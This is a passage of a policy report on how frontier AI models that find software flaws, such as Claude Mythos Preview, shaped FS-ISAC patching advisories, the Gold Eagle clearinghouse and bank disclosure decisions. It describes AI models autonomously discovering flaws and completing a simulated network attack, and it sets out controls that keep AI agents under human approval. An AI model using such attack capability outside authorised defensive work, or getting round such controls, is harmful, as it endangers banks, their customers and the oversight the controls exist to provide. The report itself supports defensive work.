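It also works one firm at a time. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, had proposed its own list of AI risks. In 2026, the public-interest group Better Markets sent the board a *Response to Consultation* that called the list comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". But a bank that checks its AI supplier thoroughly still cannot do much about a thousand other banks choosing the same one. Respondents to the Treasury had raised this problem in 2024, and some wanted the authorities to monitor how much the sector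 depended on a few AI companies.

The framework may now spread beyond the United States. In the same international consultation, the Cyber Risk Institute, which co-wrote the framework, recommended that the board cite it alongside NIST's. If regulators elsewhere start to rely on it, it will matter more who helped write it. The Treasury credited financial executives, regulators and "other key stakeholders", but its two February announcements don't name any consumer group or mention a public comment period on the drafts.

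## Guidance and threat sharing in the age of AI-found software flaws

FS-ISAC's guidance is better documented, since it publishes that work under its own name. In 2024 its AI Risk Working Group produced six white papers on using AI securely and countering criminals who use it, according to American Banker's *Banks unite to tackle AI risks with cybersecurity guidance*. The group's chair, Benjamin Dynkin of Wells Fargo, called them "point-in-time guidance". Two years later, FS-ISAC responded to a new AI model by telling banks to change how they maintain nearly all their software.

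### Claude Mythos Preview and the April advisory

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a staff note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), summarizes the evidence. In Anthropic's own tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network without human help.

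Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model to do this. The skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so banks had to expect other companies' models to acquire them too. OpenAI soon announced models with broadly similar abilities.

Within a week, Wall Street banks had begun testing Anthropic's Mythos model and the Bank of England planned to discuss it with banks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026). Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that fears of an outage that would stop banks from sending money helped trigger Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concern about AI.

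FS-ISAC published *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a short "sector risk advisory" with nine recommended actions, twelve days after Anthropic's announcement. It is mainly about patching, which means installing a software maker's corrections. Banks have reason to patch slowly, because a faulty patch can take down a payment system. Engineers test each patch first and often wait for a quiet weekend to install it.

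FS-ISAC argued that this had been tolerable only because attackers were slow too. They needed time to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and they had to choose which flaws were worth the effort. AI removes both limits. A model can attempt an attack as soon as a flaw becomes public, and it makes minor flaws worth attacking too, particularly if it can chain several together. The usual severity scores rate each flaw separately, so a bank that relies on them alone may fix the wrong flaws first. Old software is especially exposed because an AI tool can identify which version a bank is running and look up its known flaws.

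FS-ISAC told banks to patch in "days, not weeks", starting with systems that face the internet. It also told them to clear their backlog of known flaws even if this delayed new products, replace software its maker no longer supports, report patching speed to the board, and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. FS-ISAC said there was an "unknown window" before attackers got the new capabilities, and wanted banks to use that time.

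The advisory contains no data to support the deadline. The IMF staff's note cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that intruders now need an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they enter to others, 65% less than a year earlier. But that measures speed after a break-in, so it supports dividing up networks more than any particular patching deadline. And when attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, fast patching doesn't help.

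Small banks would also struggle to meet the deadline because they can't patch the systems their core providers run for them. They can only ask how quickly the providers patch them.

### What changed by July

By July 2026 FS-ISAC had published an update under the same title. It said that AI had advanced faster than many organizations could adapt, and that the new version reflected lessons from members with access to frontier models.

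| Subject | April 2026 | Update, by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 9 | 12 |
| Time to fix a flaw | Days | Hours or days, depending on exposure and risk |
| Oldest acceptable software | Two major versions behind the current one | One major version behind |
| AI agents | No specific rules; human oversight of AI tools in general | A separate action with detailed limits |
| Open-source software | Delay adopting new software until others have had time to find flaws | The same, plus an inventory of all components and replacement of abandoned ones |
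| Administrators' and machine accounts | General access controls | A separate action, including fast ways to revoke passwords and keys |

In April, FS-ISAC told banks to assume that attackers were exploiting, or would soon exploit, every flaw. Banks could hardly have followed this advice, because a large bank may have thousands of unpatched flaws and the assumption doesn't help it decide which to fix first. The July update improved the advice by keeping the assumption as a default but tying deadlines to exposure and risk. This is closer to the view of CISA, whose acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August.

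The most substantial addition covers AI agents, models that take actions through other software. FS-ISAC wants banks to separate the model from the authority to act. If a model flags an employee's account as taken over by a thief, it can propose locking the account. Ordinary code then checks the bank's rules, locks the account if they allow it, and records what happened. The model never holds a password. A person must approve consequential actions, such as making a payment or deleting data.

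Waiting for a person slows the response, and FS-ISAC also wants banks to respond "at machine speed". It proposes that banks decide in advance when a system may act alone, for instance to isolate a machine that almost certainly has malicious software on it. That seems workable for clear cases, but such rules will be harder to write for a system that processes payments, where a false alarm could do as much damage as an attack.

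FS-ISAC leaves another conflict unresolved. It tells banks to install fixes within hours or days, but also to wait before adopting new open-source software. Both make sense separately, but banks can't do both when a fix comes in a new open-source release.

### Who recommended the guidance

The advisory's most prominent support appears to have come from Britain. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together Britain's financial authorities, its National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms, discussed Mythos on April 22. Its co-chairs, the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, then encouraged firms to review recent guidance from FS-ISAC, according to William James of Reuters. James didn't name the document, but it was very probably the advisory, which FS-ISAC had published three days earlier.

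The co-chairs also called the industry "prepared" for the new models, which seems at odds with an advisory that told firms their traditional assumptions about managing flaws "no longer hold".

The recommendation came from CMORG, which had worked with FS-ISAC on a 2025 review of guidance on generative AI, as CIR Magazine's *New guidance on AI risk for financial services firms* reported. In June 2026 CMORG issued its own guidance on frontier AI and warned that firms might have to cut the time they take to fix flaws from weeks to days, or even hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). FS-ISAC's update includes the same range of times. Either group may have influenced the other, or both may have drawn the same conclusion from the same models.

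The closest American parallel is a pair of letters that New York's Department of Financial Services sent on May 21 to the firms it regulates. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*, the department recommended that firms reassess patching timelines, map their dependence on suppliers, test AI-generated code more carefully, and check whether their monitoring systems could keep up with AI-enabled attacks. Much of this overlaps with FS-ISAC's advice, but that alone doesn't show that New York relied on it.

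Neither the federal banking regulators nor the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, is known to have recommended the advisory. Adrian and colleagues cite FS-ISAC's 2025 threat report but not the advisory, although the advisory came out before their note.

Even a clear recommendation would not make FS-ISAC's deadlines binding. Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) explains that New York's letters impose no new legal requirements but signal that the department expects firms to take concrete steps. If a New York examiner finds that a bank takes three weeks to patch an internet-facing server, the examiner can't penalize the bank for missing FS-ISAC's target but can ask why it considered three weeks safe. A poor answer could reveal a breach of rules that already bind the bank.

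British supervisors are in much the same position. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, issued the *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* with the Bank of England and the Treasury. The statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". In September the FCA published a review of frontier AI that also added no rules. Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave* nevertheless treated the review as a preview of the questions supervisors would ask.

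### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

FS-ISAC's advice can help a bank patch faster, but the patches have to come from the companies and volunteers who maintain the software. Someone has to report newly found flaws to them, and AI models now find flaws in very large numbers. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary clearinghouse to handle these flaws. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it together.

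The law firm Wiley described the process in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). In outline, it works like this:

1. **Intake:** a company or software developer reports a flaw that an AI model has found.
2. **Validation:** the clearinghouse checks that the flaw is real.
3. **Removal of duplicates:** it combines reports of the same flaw.
4. **Disclosure:** it notifies the software's maker through VINCE, a platform from Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses for this purpose.
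5. **Patch priority:** it tells agencies and companies which flaws to fix first, and helps distribute the patches.

Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that ten organizations don't all pay for AI models to examine the same code.

Unlike FS-ISAC, whose members share attack reports with each other, Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws from every industry, ideally before anyone has exploited them, and sends them to whoever can fix the software. FS-ISAC also keeps regulators out of its members' channels, whereas the Treasury, which helps manage Gold Eagle, includes a bank regulator.

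FS-ISAC has no stated role in Gold Eagle. The White House credited "industry partners" without naming any, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* also noted. FS-ISAC would be a natural partner, given its ties to the Treasury and CISA. But in its updated advisory, which may predate the launch, FS-ISAC tells members to coordinate through FS-ISAC and doesn't mention the clearinghouse.

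The White House also did not mention the AI-ISAC, the center for sharing AI-related threat information that the AI Action Plan had proposed a year earlier. It is unclear whether Gold Eagle has replaced it. The two ideas overlap, but a clearinghouse for software flaws might not cover threats such as deepfakes or attempts to corrupt a bank's fraud model.

### The case for a federal hub, and the doubts

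Banks share much of their software with each other and with the rest of the economy. Adrian and colleagues consider this the main danger to financial stability, because AI can expose the same weakness at many institutions at once, even though it may not invent new kinds of attack. They also argue that private firms have too little incentive to protect everyone else. FS-ISAC can warn thousands of financial firms about a flaw in a widely used program, but not the power companies and telephone networks those firms depend on. A federal hub could reach all of them and notice when a bank and a hospital report the same flaw.

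*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. The White House had boasted of patching flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", but it gave no figures for reports received or flaws fixed. AI has made flaws easy to find, but someone still has to write, test and install each patch. A clearinghouse that handles the steps before that very well could simply move the backlog to the software makers.

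Another worry is duplication, because a bank's security team now has many places to send a report and little guidance on which to choose. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes Gold Eagle's place among existing federal programs, such as NIST's National Vulnerability Database, as still developing. California announced its own AI cyber defense program in August, and the Linux Foundation is working with companies to secure important open-source software.

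Trust may be the hardest problem. A collection of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service that stole it. It would also be useful to the Department of War, which attacks computer networks as well as defending them. The White House didn't say in its announcement whether the government could keep a flaw secret for its own use, or whether bank examiners could see what banks submitted. Clear answers to both questions would probably attract more reports than another promise of speed.

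### Legal protection for sharing

A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A report creates a dated record that the bank knew about a flaw. If attackers exploit that flaw at the bank a month later, customers may use the record to argue that the bank was negligent.

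The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to reduce this kind of fear. It protects companies from some liability when they monitor their networks or share information about threats and defenses with the government or each other. It also has provisions on confidentiality and regulatory enforcement. Its antitrust protection is particularly useful to FS-ISAC because FS-ISAC's members are competitors who meet to exchange information.

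*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advised companies to check whether the law covers everything they would do through Gold Eagle, and noted that the law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A long renewal had widespread support in early September, but that didn't guarantee a vote by the end of the month, so a bank has to confirm the law's status before sharing information after that date. If the law has lapsed, a contract with the clearinghouse could still keep a report confidential, but it wouldn't bind a customer who decided to sue.

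### Whom should a bank tell?

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to examine a supplier's file-transfer program, and the model reports a flaw that would let an outsider download customers' documents. Hundreds of other banks and many hospitals also use the program.

The bank's engineers should first confirm the flaw, because models also report flaws that aren't there. Then they can protect the bank itself, perhaps by switching off the vulnerable feature.

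The supplier should probably hear about the flaw next, since usually only the supplier can fix its program. People who find flaws normally report them privately and allow time for a patch before publishing anything. CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan issued guidance on such disclosure the day after Gold Eagle's launch, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

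The bank could also report the flaw to Gold Eagle. This is most useful if the supplier is slow to respond, or if the flaw affects other industries, as it does here. The bank's lawyers would first want to settle questions such as who at the bank may send the report and whether sending it gives up the confidentiality of their legal advice.

Deciding when to tell FS-ISAC is harder. If the bank gives the full details to thousands of member firms before a patch exists, a single leak gives attackers the method. Even a vague alert telling members to switch off one feature shows an attacker where to look. The bank could instead use the most restrictive sharing label and tell only a few affected firms, which could help the supplier test its fix. FS-ISAC encourages this kind of cooperation before disclosure in its advisories.

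Once the supplier releases the patch, attackers can use AI to find firms that haven't installed it, so a wide alert from FS-ISAC becomes much more useful than secrecy. The target of hours or days matters most at this point.

If the bank discovers that someone has already used the flaw to take documents, it must also report the incident to its regulators through the usual channels. Telling Gold Eagle about the flaw doesn't meet this requirement.
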